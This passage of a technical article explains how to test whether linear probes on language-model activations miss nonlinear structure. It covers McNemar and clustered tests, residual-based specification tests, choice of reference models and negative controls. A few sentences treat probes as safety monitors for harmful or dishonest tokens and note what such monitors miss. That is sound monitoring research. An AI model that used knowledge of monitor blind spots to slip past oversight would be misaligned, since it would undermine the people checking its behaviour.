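| Linear probe right | 1,640 | 60 |
| Linear probe wrong | 140 | 160 |

Only the 200 items on which the models disagree tell us which one is better. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the difference between wins and losses would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$. The test statistic, from what statisticians call McNemar's test, is

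$$z = \frac{140 - 60}{\sqrt{140 + 60}} \approx 5.7.$$

Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets gives a $z$ of only 3.8, because it ignores that both models mostly get the same items right or wrong. The paired comparison is correct here and also more sensitive.

But the coin-toss argument assumes that the items are independent, and probing datasets often come from templates. Say the 2,000 items are 100 sentence templates with 20 pairs of names in each. If the reference has learned to handle a particular sentence structure, it will tend to win on many items from that template at once. If the paired differences correlate at 0.3 within a template, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of

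$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.3 = 6.7.$$

The standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.8 points and $z$ falls to about 2.2. The 2,000 items give about as much information as 300 independent ones. The researcher doesn't need to know the correlation, because they can average the difference within each template and treat the 100 averages as the data.

The linear probe's estimation error must still be subtracted from the gap. If its learning curve suggests that unlimited data would add 1.5 points of accuracy, the statistic becomes $(4.0 - 1.5)/1.8 \approx 1.4$, which is below the usual one-sided cut-off of 1.64. The same 80 extra correct answers can therefore look like overwhelming or inconclusive evidence. Uncertainty in the 1.5-point estimate would weaken the result further.

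These statistics describe two particular fitted models. A new training sample or a new random initialization of the reference would give a somewhat different gap. Researchers have to retrain the models to measure that variation, however large the test set is.

### Choosing among layers and seeds

Researchers rarely run just one comparison. Testing each layer of a 32-layer language model gives them 32 chances to find a gap. If every layer were perfectly linear and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

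Random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting point, can bias the comparison in the reference's favour. The reference gives a different result with each seed, while a penalised linear probe has only one solution. A researcher who picks the reference's best seed on the test set therefore inflates its score but not the linear probe's. With five seeds and normally distributed scores, the best score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over seeds avoids this bias, as does choosing the seed, the layer and all other settings on separate validation data and then testing once on untouched data.

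The simplest correction for testing every layer is to divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). For 32 layers, this raises the one-sided cut-off for $z$ from 1.64 to about 3.0. The independent-items result of 5.7 would still be significant, but the clustered result of 2.2 would not.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the tests are highly correlated. Shah and Bühlmann (2017), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, offer an alternative that accounts for the correlation. They simulate datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, run all the tests on each one and record the most extreme result. They then compare the most extreme result from the real data with the recorded ones. They used this method to check whether a linear model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients missed squares and products of its 10 predictors.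 A single classical test gave a p-value of about 10%, while trying 100 penalty settings and correcting for the search gave one below 1%.

For probes, a researcher can simulate the null by randomly swapping the two models' results, one whole template at a time. Making the same swaps at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. Collecting the largest $z$ from each round of swaps gives the distribution to compare against. The test is approximate because the null hypothesis doesn't require the two models to have the same pattern of errors.

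### Testing the residuals

A researcher can also examine the linear probe's errors directly. If the property is linear in the activations, the residuals (labels minus predictions) of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with every function of the activations, so no learner can predict them from the activations. If a flexible learner predicts the probe's residuals on new data, either the probe is misspecified or its weights are not yet the best linear ones. A residual test adjusts for the second possibility.

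Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, develop a test of this kind for a class of models that economists use to estimate causal effects. For an ordinary linear regression it reduces to these steps:

1. Split the cases into two parts, A and B.
2. On part A, fit the linear model and train any learner to predict its residuals from the activations. Scale and cap the learner's output so that it lies between −1 and 1, and call the result $\hat w(h)$.
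3. On part B, refit the linear model and compute its residuals $\hat r_i$.
4. Compute $T = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{n_B}} \sum_{i \in B} \hat w(h_i)\,\hat r_i$, where $n_B$ is the number of cases in part B, and reject linearity if $T$ is large compared with a standard normal variable.

The standard error $\hat\sigma$ uses only the part of $\hat w$ that no linear function of the activations can reproduce, which accounts for the linear weights being estimated. Scheidegger and colleagues also set a minimum for $\hat\sigma$, because under the null the learner is fitting noise and its output may have almost no variance.

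In the example with a product term, the residual of the best linear predictor is $0.5x_1x_2 + \varepsilon$. A learner that learns the product outputs $\hat w = x_1x_2$, and 100 cases in part B give an expected $T$ of about 10. If irrelevant activations make the learner so much worse that its output matches the sign of the product in only 60% of cases, the expected $T$ is about 1.4 with 100 cases and 2.9 with 400. A poor learner makes the test less sensitive, but it doesn't make false rejections more common, because it wasn't trained on part B. The test can therefore refute linearity, but a failure to reject doesn't confirm it, and the same is true of finding no gap.

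Shah and Bühlmann calibrate their version of the test by simulation, so they don't need to split the data. When there are fewer activations than cases and the noise is normal, the residuals under the null are the noise with its linear part removed. Scaling them to a fixed length also removes the noise variance, so their distribution has no unknown parameters. The researcher draws random normal noise, removes its linear part, scales the result and trains the learner on it, perhaps 249 times. The p-value is the share of runs, counting the real one, in which the learner fits at least as well as it fits the real residuals. Overfitting doesn't invalidate the test, because under the null the learner overfits the simulated residuals just as much.

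If the learner is a least-squares regression on extra variables, such as all squares and products of the activations, this procedure is equivalent to the classical F-test for adding those variables. More selective learners can detect a signal more often. Shah and Bühlmann simulated signals with between 1 and 54 quadratic terms and set the noise so that the F-test detected them half the time. Their test detected them more often in many settings, most clearly when only a few terms mattered.

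### Residual tests for logistic probes

Most probes predict categories, and the residuals of a logistic regression depend on its unknown weights even after scaling. In *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019) solve this by splitting the data in half and adding a correction step. They fit logistic regressions with a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero, and train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the residuals from one half. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, which leaves some linear signal in the residuals that a forest could detect even when the model is correct. They therefore regress the forest's predictions on the features and keep only what this regression can't explain before computing the statistic on the other half. This removes most of the linear probe's estimation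 error from the comparison.

Their first theorem shows that the statistic is then approximately standard normal under the null, whatever learner produced the predictions. It assumes that only a few true weights are nonzero, the inputs are bounded, and no case has a probability too close to 0 or 1. Another theorem, on the test's power, shows that when the linear model is misspecified, the statistic shifts by an amount that measures the overlap between the learner's predictions and the signal the linear model missed. If the predictions are unrelated to that signal, the shift is near zero and the test rejects about as rarely as it would under the null.

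Janková and colleagues simulated 800 cases with 500 features. They gave five features a weight of 1 and added the product of two of them to the log-odds. With a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features, the test rejected linearity at the 5% level in the following shares of runs. The "oracle" is the same test given only the five relevant features.

| Weight of the product term | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
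|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test, all 500 features | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, 5 features | 0.04 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The false-positive rate is close to the intended 5%. Janková and colleagues describe the loss of power compared with the oracle as relatively small, which is fair for the larger effects. But the test missed a product term with the same weight as each linear term in 86% of runs. In a more realistic simulation based on gene-expression data from smokers with suspected lung cancer, the test rejected in 5% of runs without a nonlinear effect, 77% with squared terms and 81% with products.

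In *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026) arrange a model's residuals on a 6-by-6 grid according to the ranks of the two strongest inputs, then score the pattern with a small pretrained neural network. They calibrate the test with a parametric bootstrap, drawing new labels from the fitted probabilities, refitting the model and recomputing the statistic 199 times. Across 60 simulated settings, tests using networks trained by the same recipe rejected correct models 5.02% of the time on average. On the records of 8,873 hospital patients, the test rejected a linear model of in-hospital death, and the grid showed that both low and high values of blood pressure and breathing rate raised the risk. This pattern was not visible in a calibration curve, which compares predicted with observed frequencies.

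Calibration curves are a poor check on probes for the same reason. A linear probe for exclusive-or predicts 50% for every case and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The grid would reveal the problem if it used the right two features. But it cannot reveal errors that cancel within each cell. Ebrahim and colleagues compute other patterns that their network fails to detect.

### A permutation test based on a neural network

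Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, test one input at a time. They train a network to predict the outcome and compute how fast its output changes with the chosen input at every data point. If the relationship is linear, this slope is the same everywhere. They fit a smooth curve to the slope's deviations from its average and use the size of the curve's coefficients as the test statistic.

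To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, they fit an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, with the chosen input forced to be linear. They shuffle this model's residuals, add them back to its predictions and retrain the network on the new outcomes. The shuffled data keep the linear effect of the chosen input and the nonlinear effects of the others. With 500 cases, five independent inputs and 500 shuffles per test, the test rejected linearity at the 5% level at these rates:

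| True effect of the input | Share of 300 simulations rejecting linearity |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 |
| Quadratic | 1.00 |
| Cubic | 1.00 |
| Sine wave | 0.86 |
| Absolute value | 0.94 |

These rates are better than those of Janková and colleagues, but the problem is much easier, with 5 inputs instead of 500 and no products of inputs. If the outcome depends on $x_1x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ varies with $x_2$, and a curve drawn against $x_1$ alone would be flat. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since testing each of 4,096 activations with 500 shuffles would mean training about two million networks. Single activations are also rarely the natural unit to test, because a probe usually combines many of them.

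### Older tests from econometrics

Economists have tested regressions for missed nonlinearity since at least 1969, when Ramsey proposed the RESET test. As *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes it, the analyst refits the regression with the second, third and fourth powers of its own predictions as extra inputs and tests whether their coefficients are all zero. This adds three parameters regardless of the number of inputs, which would suit wide layers. In the example with a product term, the squared prediction is $(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2)^2 = 0.5 + 0.5x_1x_2$, so RESET recovers the missing term exactly. For exclusive-or, the linear prediction is constant, so its powers are too, and RESET detects nothing. In 1993, Lee, White and Granger proposed adding hidden units with random weights, as in an untrained neural network, and testing whether their outputs correlate with the residuals. Other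 economists used kernel methods to predict the residuals, but Scheidegger and colleagues point out that these work only with a few inputs and lack clear guidelines for how much to smooth.

### Using residual tests on activations

A limited literature search found no study that applies a residual test to a neural network's activations, though one may exist. The tests would suit the problem well, but when there are more activations than cases, the linear model usually leaves no training residuals to predict. The parametric bootstrap also fails in that case, because the fitted probabilities are all close to 0 or 1 and the simulated labels repeat the real ones.

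The lasso versions avoid this by assuming that few weights matter. The theory of Janková and colleagues requires the number of nonzero weights to be small compared with $\sqrt{n}/\log p$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $p$ the number of inputs. For 4,000 cases and 4,096 activations, this ratio is about 8. Information in language models is often spread over many activations, so a probe would rarely satisfy this condition.

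A researcher could instead reduce the activations to their top 100 principal components, for example, and run the least-squares version with several thousand cases. The null hypothesis is then that the property is linear in those 100 components, so a rejection may not hold for the full layer. In the earlier example, the third activation held the product $x_1x_2$. If the reduction discards a component like that one, the test will reject linearity even though a linear probe on the full layer could read the property perfectly.

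## Choosing and training the reference model

The quality of the reference limits the quality of the lower bound on misspecification, and every practical reference detects some kinds of nonlinearity more easily than others. The months of the year are a useful test case because some language models arrange them in a circle, as Lee and colleagues note in their survey. Suppose a layer spaces the 12 months evenly around a circle. A linear probe can separate summer from the rest of the year, because a straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring points. But odd- and even-numbered months alternate around the circle, so separating them takes a polynomial of degree 6 in the two coordinates.

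Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this pattern with $2N$ points on a circle for every $N$ from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance, while those of degree $N$ classified at least 98.5% of held-out points correctly. For the months, a linear probe and a quadratic reference would therefore both perform at chance, with a gap of zero between them, even though the two coordinates completely determine the answer.

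### Polynomial models

A quadratic model, $f(x) = b + w^\top x + x^\top W x$, easily detects exclusive-or, a logical "and", and properties that depend on the distance from a centre. It misses products of three features and can follow a sharp threshold only roughly. (The fitted products can also help to diagnose the cause of a gap.)

With 4,096 activations there are $4{,}096 \times 4{,}097 / 2$ squares and products, or about 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to fit a full quadratic probe to 512 activations and could not fit one to 768 within their computing limits. Kernel ridge regression fits the same functions without listing the products, using only the value of $(x^\top z + 1)^2$ for each pair of training cases. But it still needs more data than a few thousand cases. Even if the labels were pure noise, more than 20,000 of the 8.4 million terms would have correlations with them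 at least three standard errors from zero, and a few thousand cases are too few to distinguish these terms from one product that really predicts the label.

A low-rank model keeps only a few products, each of two weighted sums:

$$f(x) = b + w^\top x + \sum_{r=1}^{R} \alpha_r\,(u_r^\top x + c_r)(v_r^\top x + d_r).$$

With one product ($R=1$), the model has 12,292 parameters. Each weighted sum can include all the activations, so one product is enough to compute exclusive-or, whichever directions carry the two features. Lee and Kondor tested this by predicting the areas of rectangles from 64 noisy activations that mixed each rectangle's width and height. The linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.853, the model with one product 0.984, and the full quadratic 1.000.

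Low-rank models miss properties that need many products. The same-country property is a sum of one product per country, so with 50 countries a single product would capture only a small part of it. The fit can also get stuck in a poor solution. Lee and Kondor ran it from 30 to 50 random starting points and kept the fit with the best validation score.

For each degree $k$ from 2 to 5, Oldfield and colleagues add 64 terms of the form $\lambda_r (u_r^\top x)^k$, which comes to about a million parameters when the activation vector $x$ has 4,096 dimensions.

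### Kernels, nearest neighbours and trees

A radial-basis kernel model gives each training case a weight and lets its influence fade with distance:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A nearest-neighbour model is even simpler, and predicts the average label of the $k$ closest training cases. Both models can detect isolated clusters and smooth curves of any shape, if each new case has training cases close enough to it.

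Both fail when the relevant features contribute little to the distance. For example, the property might be the exclusive-or of two features with values of +1 and −1, in a layer that also has 98 irrelevant, normally distributed activations with variance 1. A difference in the sign of one feature adds 4 to the squared distance between two cases. The irrelevant activations add 196 on average, with a standard deviation of 28, so the nearest neighbours are almost a random sample with respect to the property. More data helps slowly, because halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour in $m$ dimensions takes about $2^m$ times as many cases, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions.

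Tree ensembles have nearly the opposite weakness. An ensemble computes $f(x) = \sum_m T_m(x)$, where each tree $T_m$ assigns one value to each box marked out by its thresholds. Ensembles easily detect thresholds in single activations and combinations of a few activations, and they can ignore irrelevant activations. They do badly when the property depends on a weighted sum of many activations, because they have to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps. Exclusive-or is also hard, even when a single activation carries each of the two features. Splitting on either activation alone doesn't improve the prediction, so a tree that picks the best split at each step will choose one of the two only by chance.

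*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) took activations from networks that model systems of atoms and removed everything that a linear function of chemical composition could explain. Ridge regression then failed to predict average atomic mass ($R^2$ of about −0.003), but boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, reached 0.68 to 0.95. The paper calls this inflation and recommends linear probes, which is reasonable for its question of what remains linearly accessible. For a researcher testing for misspecification, however, the trees' result is the correct one, because the remaining activations did predict atomic mass nonlinearly.

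### Networks with one hidden layer

The most common reference is a small neural network with $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \max(0,\; u_j^\top x + c_j).$$

Each unit outputs zero on one side of a plane and rises steadily on the other. Two units are enough for exclusive-or, since they can compute $|x_1 + x_2|$, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Networks work well for properties that depend on a few weighted sums, whatever the weights are. Patterns that alternate many times need more units and are harder to learn by gradient descent.

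With 4,096 activations and 128 hidden units, the network has 524,545 parameters. The medical study described earlier trained networks with 128 hidden units on 800 cases, or several hundred parameters per case. Early stopping and penalties make such training possible, but the networks could easily have performed much worse than the best possible predictor, so the small gap in that study is weak evidence of linearity.

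*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the same functional form, with a penalty that keeps most hidden units at zero for any given token. It also tests sets of 16 classifiers that flag a token as harmful or dishonest if any one of them fires. If all 16 classifiers are linear, the unflagged region is convex (it has no dents or holes). Such a set can detect a property present at both ends of a direction, but not one present only in the middle.

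### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine is a kernel model that learns which directions should count towards the distance. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply it to language-model activations with the kernel

$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\right),$$

where $L$ sets how fast influence fades and the matrix $M$ sets the weight of each direction. $M$ starts as the identity, which treats all directions alike. The method then repeats two steps:

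1. Fit a kernel regression $\hat f$ to the training data with the current $M$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\hat f$ at every training case and replace $M$ with the average of $\nabla \hat f\, \nabla \hat f^\top$.

For exclusive-or, a perfect first fit would be proportional to $x_1x_2$, whose gradient is $(x_2, x_1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The first two diagonal entries of the new $M$ are then equal and positive, and all its other entries are zero, so the irrelevant activations no longer affect the distance. But if the first fit learns almost nothing, its gradients are mostly noise and give the later rounds little useful information. The method should work best for smooth properties that depend on a few directions. Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

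They compared it with linear probes on four hallucination-detection tasks. The percentages below are accuracies for the best single layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Task | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 92.8 ± 0.2 |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 78.6 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.5 |
| FAVA | 63.9 ± 3.1 | 62.6 ± 4.6 | 57.8 ± 4.2 |
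| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 ± 5.3 | 68.6 ± 5.7 | 67.9 ± 4.9 |

The nonlinear model clearly leads only on the general task, for which Beaglehole and colleagues transferred directions learned on question answering. Its lead may therefore reflect better transfer rather than a better fit to the original task. On the general task, it leads linear regression by 3.4 points and logistic regression by 11. The 7.6-point difference between the two linear methods is more than twice the nonlinear model's lead over linear regression. A researcher who had used only logistic regression would have reported the 11-point gap.

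### Parameter counts and principal components

For 4,096 activations, the models have the following numbers of fitted parameters:

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Quadratic in the top 64 principal components | 2,145 |
| Linear probe | 4,097 |
| Linear probe plus products of the top 64 components | 6,177 |
| Linear probe plus one product of two weighted sums | 12,292 |
| Network with 128 hidden units | 524,545 |
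| Degree-5 polynomial with 64 terms per degree | 1,052,929 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |

Kernel models have one weight per training case, and a recursive feature machine also computes a matrix $M$ with 8.4 million distinct entries. Trees get larger with more data, up to limits the researcher sets.

A parameter count is only a rough guide to how much data a model needs, because penalties and early stopping limit how freely its parameters can vary. Oldfield and colleagues trained their million-parameter polynomials on about 69,000 prompts, and they expect that both polynomials and neural networks would need stronger regularisation on small datasets.

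Reducing the activations to their top 64 principal components makes a quadratic model almost 4,000 times smaller, but it may discard directions that the probed property depends on. When Lee and Kondor tested whether a word is singular or plural, the quadratic model on 64 components did worse than the plain linear probe at every model size, because the reduction discarded more information than the quadratic terms could recover. With 1,024 activations, the quadratic model's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.855, compared with 0.929 for the linear probe. A safer design keeps all the activations in the linear part and uses the components only for the quadratic terms.

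Another option is to use the scores of simpler linear probes as inputs instead of the activations. Lee and Kondor did this for subject–verb agreement, which depends on whether the subject and the verb have the same number. They trained 30 grammatical probes on each of three small Pythia language models and applied them to both words, which gave 60 scores. A linear model of the scores reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a model with one product reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic model reached only 0.82 to 0.87, although it contains the one-product model as a special case. It fitted the training data almost perfectly, which suggests overfitting.

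Models trained directly on the two words' activations, including one with products, fell 20 to 32 points short of the one-product model. A researcher with only these models could have badly underestimated a nonlinear dependence whose form is known. But using the scores requires extra labels, and the researcher has to guess which simpler properties matter.

### Building the reference on top of the linear probe

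A reference is nested if it contains the linear probe as a special case. The simplest way to arrange this is to fit the probe first, freeze it and train a correction:

$$f(x) = \underbrace{\hat w^\top x + \hat b}_{\text{frozen linear probe}} + g(x), \qquad g = 0 \text{ at the start}.$$

For a yes-or-no property, the sum is the predicted log-odds. Oldfield and colleagues build their polynomials this way. They freeze the linear probe, add the second-degree terms and freeze those, and continue up to degree 5.

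Nesting makes a gap easier to interpret because the two models differ only in $g$. A separately trained network can perform worse than the linear probe, which makes it unusable as a reference. Nesting also prevents this, because the researcher keeps $g = 0$ if no correction improves the validation loss, and the gap is then zero. Trees gain the most from nesting because they approximate a weighted sum of many activations badly, and the frozen probe supplies that sum.

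However, the gain from $g$ can come partly or wholly from repairing a badly fitted linear probe rather than from nonlinearity. Two hidden units can compute an exactly linear function, because $\max(0,z) - \max(0,-z) = z$, and a square is nearly linear over a narrow range away from zero. To check for this, a researcher can also train a linear correction with the same procedure and data. Any gain from the linear correction reflects estimation error in the original probe, and only the further gain from $g$ counts towards misspecification.

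### Changes of coordinates

Lee and Kondor propose a general principle for choosing a family of probes. Imagine two language models that give the same score to every possible next token on every input. Each model computes these scores by multiplying its last layer's activations, $h$ or $h_*$, by a readout matrix, $\Lambda$ or $\Lambda_*$, so that

$$\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

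Suppose that both layers have $d$ activations, that the activations in $h$ span all $d$ dimensions, and that both matrices have rank $d$. Solving $d$ independent rows of these equations for $h_*$ then gives $h_* = Gh$, with the same invertible matrix $G$ for every input. If the readouts also include constants, the activations can differ by a fixed shift as well, which gives the affine change of coordinates $h_* = Gh + t$.

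Since the two models behave identically, Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should not find a property in one and miss it in the other. The family must therefore be closed under affine changes, so that if $f(h)$ is in the family, $f(Gh+t)$ is too. They also require the probes to be shallow, meaning that every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. By their theorem, the only continuous families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree and the family containing only the zero function. Linear probes are the polynomials up to degree 1, and full quadratic probes are those up to degree 2.

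In one dimension, for example, replacing $h$ with $h+t$ turns $h^2$ into $h^2 + 2th + t^2$, which is still a quadratic. The same shift moves the kink in a hidden unit $\max(0,h)$, and weighted sums of a finite list of functions can't produce kinks at every possible position.

The theorem is a weak argument against neural networks. A network with 128 hidden units is still a 128-unit network after an affine change of coordinates, because its first-layer weights can absorb the change. Lee and Kondor recommend low-rank polynomials because they also keep their form under a change of coordinates. Neither class meets the theorem's other requirement, that the sum of two models stay in the class. The sum of two 128-unit networks generally needs 256 units, and the sum of two one-product polynomials generally needs two products. The symmetry argument does count against trees and against kernels with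 a fixed distance.

In one experiment, Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine changes to 29 coordinates derived from a small Pythia model and retrained each probe after every change. They averaged the results over five properties that combine simpler grammatical features:

| Probe | Mean AUC | Variation across coordinates (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| One product | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
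| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
| Neural network | 0.848 | 0.188 |

The network scored far below the linear probe, so it was probably badly trained or much too small. Lee and Kondor matched its parameter count to another probe's. If that probe was the one-product model, which has 91 parameters here, the network had only about three hidden units. The result is weak evidence about networks of the size researchers normally use as references.

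Even the linear probe's score varied slightly, because a penalty on large weights depends on the choice of coordinates, although the family of linear functions does not. A larger gap in the theory is that the exact symmetry holds only at the last layer, while most researchers probe the middle layers. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that other symmetries may apply in those layers.

A researcher can check a reference model by rotating or stretching the activations, then retraining both the reference and the linear probe. An affine change of coordinates alters neither the best possible prediction nor the set of linear functions, so the true misspecification stays the same. If the gap between the two models changes a lot, at least one of the fits depends on the original coordinates. Rotation is enough to test trees, but kernels and nearest neighbours need stretching because rotation leaves all distances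 unchanged.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following procedure assumes a few thousand labelled cases:

1. Split the data once into training, validation and test sets, keeping all cases from the same template or question together. Every model uses the same split. Compute means, scales and principal components from the training set only.
2. List the candidate references. A linear probe plus a low-rank product, a linear probe plus a small network, and a recursive feature machine are a reasonable set, because they miss different things.
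3. Give every model the same number of settings to try, say 20. For the linear probe these are different penalties and both linear and logistic regression where possible. For a network they are combinations of width, penalty and learning rate.
4. Fix the stopping rule in advance. For example, stop when the validation loss has not improved for 10 passes through the training data, and keep the weights from the best pass.
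5. Train each model that depends on a random start with at least five seeds, and report the average and the spread.
6. Choose the reference with the lowest average validation loss, write the choice down, and only then score it and the linear probe on the test set.

Researchers can easily neglect to tune the two models equally. In the agreement experiment, Lee and Kondor gave the one-product model dozens of restarts but used a single fixed penalty for logistic regression. Restarts wouldn't have helped logistic regression, which has only one solution, but a better penalty might have. The untuned penalty probably explains little of the gap of 17 to 20 points, because there were only 60 inputs. It could explain all of a smaller gap if the inputs were thousands of raw activations.

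A gap on validation data may disappear on the test set, and choosing the best settings is only one possible cause. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful prompts and scored them by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the activations of Qwen3, an open language model, a neural network beat the linear probe by 1.8 points on validation data (97.57 against 95.77). On the benchmark's own test set of about 1,700 prompts, the neural network scored 85.48 and the linear probe 85.53.

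The validation set had about 17,000 prompts, so choosing the best settings on it can't have inflated the scores by much. Every probe also lost around 10 points or more from validation to test, which suggests that the test prompts differed in kind. The network had probably learned patterns that held in the training data but not in the test data. To find out whether the linear probe is misspecified for its training data, a researcher should hold out a random part of that data as the test set, and treat a second dataset as a separate test of generalisation.

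## False alarms and negative controls

In the same-country case, the 0.45 AUC gap could be real even if only the reference model, not the language model, compares the two countries. A larger test set or a more careful estimate of the gap can't prevent this kind of false alarm, because the mistake is in interpreting the gap. Researchers instead use negative controls, cases they build so that a sound test should find nothing.

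### The data-processing objection

Pimentel and colleagues set out the general problem in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let $x$ be the input, $h$ the activations and $y$ the label, and let the mutual information $I(y;x)$ be the amount by which knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. The objection runs as follows:

1. Activations usually preserve the input's information. The network computes $h$ from $x$ alone, so the data-processing inequality gives $I(y;h) \le I(y;x)$, with equality whenever $h$ determines $x$. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same few thousand numbers, so the two sides should usually be equal.
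2. A flexible enough reference can compute any function of the activations. That includes functions that first reconstruct the input and then work out the property from it.
3. The reference will therefore succeed on any property that it could learn from the input. Most probed properties qualify, because people usually assign the labels by reading the same text.
4. Its success is then no evidence about how the network encodes the property, or whether it does so at all.

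In the same-country dataset, each label applies to half of the sentences, so the label carries one bit of information. The two names in a sentence determine its label, so any layer that preserves the names also preserves the full bit, even in an untrained network.

Premises 1 and 2 are weaker in practice than in theory. A single activation vector can lack part of the input. For example, in a model that reads from left to right, the activations at the first name can't depend on the second. No reference can learn to reconstruct arbitrary text from a middle layer with only 3,200 training sentences. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* therefore replaces mutual information with a measure for an observer who has limited data and background knowledge. For such an observer, processing can add information by making the input easier to learn from. The useful comparison is then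 between how easily a given reference learns the property from the activations and how easily it learns it from the input.

The objection also doesn't affect the comparison's basic result, because the misspecification $M$ depends only on the joint distribution of activations and labels, not on whether the network or the reference computes the property. If the linear probe is a safety monitor, a large gap still means that a better monitor could catch cases this one misses. But a researcher can't conclude that the network encodes the property nonlinearly just because a nonlinear function of this layer predicts it. To support that conclusion, they have to show that the reference does much worse without the trained network.

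### Arbitrary labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control keeps the activations but gives each distinct word a random label, and uses the same label in the probe's training and test sentences. The network can't encode these labels because the researcher invented them after the network was trained.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* applied this control to 25 language models and six languages, probing for each word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The rows below come from its results for BERT Base (Google, 2018) and Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba, 2024). Subtracting the reported selectivity from the accuracy on real labels gives the accuracy on arbitrary labels.

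| Model and property | Depth of layer | Real labels, linear / MLP | Arbitrary labels, linear / MLP | Accuracy gap | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, English inflection | 50% | 0.977 / 0.983 | 0.421 / 0.567 | +0.006 | −0.140 |
| BERT Base, English base form | 50% | 0.665 / 0.808 | 0.531 / 0.739 | +0.143 | −0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish base form | 50% | 0.878 / 0.639 | 0.875 / 0.511 | −0.239 | +0.125 |
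| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish inflection | 75% | 0.879 / 0.900 | 0.417 / 0.427 | +0.021 | +0.011 |

When probes are trained to predict arbitrary labels from BERT's representations, the MLP beats the linear probe by 15 points in one comparison and 21 in another. BERT can't contain a nonlinear code for labels that were made up after it was trained, so gaps of this size can arise even when there is no such code.

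The selectivity gap subtracts such differences from the accuracy gap on the real labels. The paper's conclusion that the MLP's extra capacity mostly captures spurious associations is reasonable for inflection, where the MLP gains less than a point on the real labels. But for base forms in BERT, the MLP is 14 points more accurate, and the subtraction cancels the entire gain.

The control is too strict for base forms because predicting one is nearly the same task as predicting an arbitrary label. In both cases the probe has to recognise the word and recall the label paired with it. This is clearest in the Chinese data, which contain 11,237 distinct words and 11,184 base forms, so almost every word has its own base form. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe's selectivity for Chinese base forms stays within 0.003 of zero at all five depths reported, while its accuracy ranges from 0.67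 to 0.91.

The paper interprets the positive selectivity gaps for Turkish as cases where an MLP extracts selective signal that a linear probe can't. But in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP is 24 points less accurate than the linear probe on real Turkish base forms. It is more selective only because its accuracy on arbitrary labels is 36 points below the linear probe's. An MLP that does so much worse can't show that the linear probe is misspecified. The Turkish dataset is the smallest of the six, with about 21,000 words, so the MLP may have had too little data. For Turkish inflection, the MLP is both more accurate and more selective in some layers of this model, but only by a point or two.

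A researcher looking for misspecification should therefore check the accuracy gap first and use the arbitrary-label scores to interpret it. It is even better, where the property allows, to ensure that no word appears in both the training and test data. Memorising labels then doesn't help on the test set, so a probe that still scores well on arbitrary labels must be using a shortcut in the labels themselves.

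### Object colours

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, encountered such a shortcut while testing whether six language models hold the answers to 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the usual colour of an object. Nadaf first read the activations with each model's own output layer (the logit lens). In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, the logit lens did not recover the answer at any layer, although adding a suitable vector to the activations made the model produce it.

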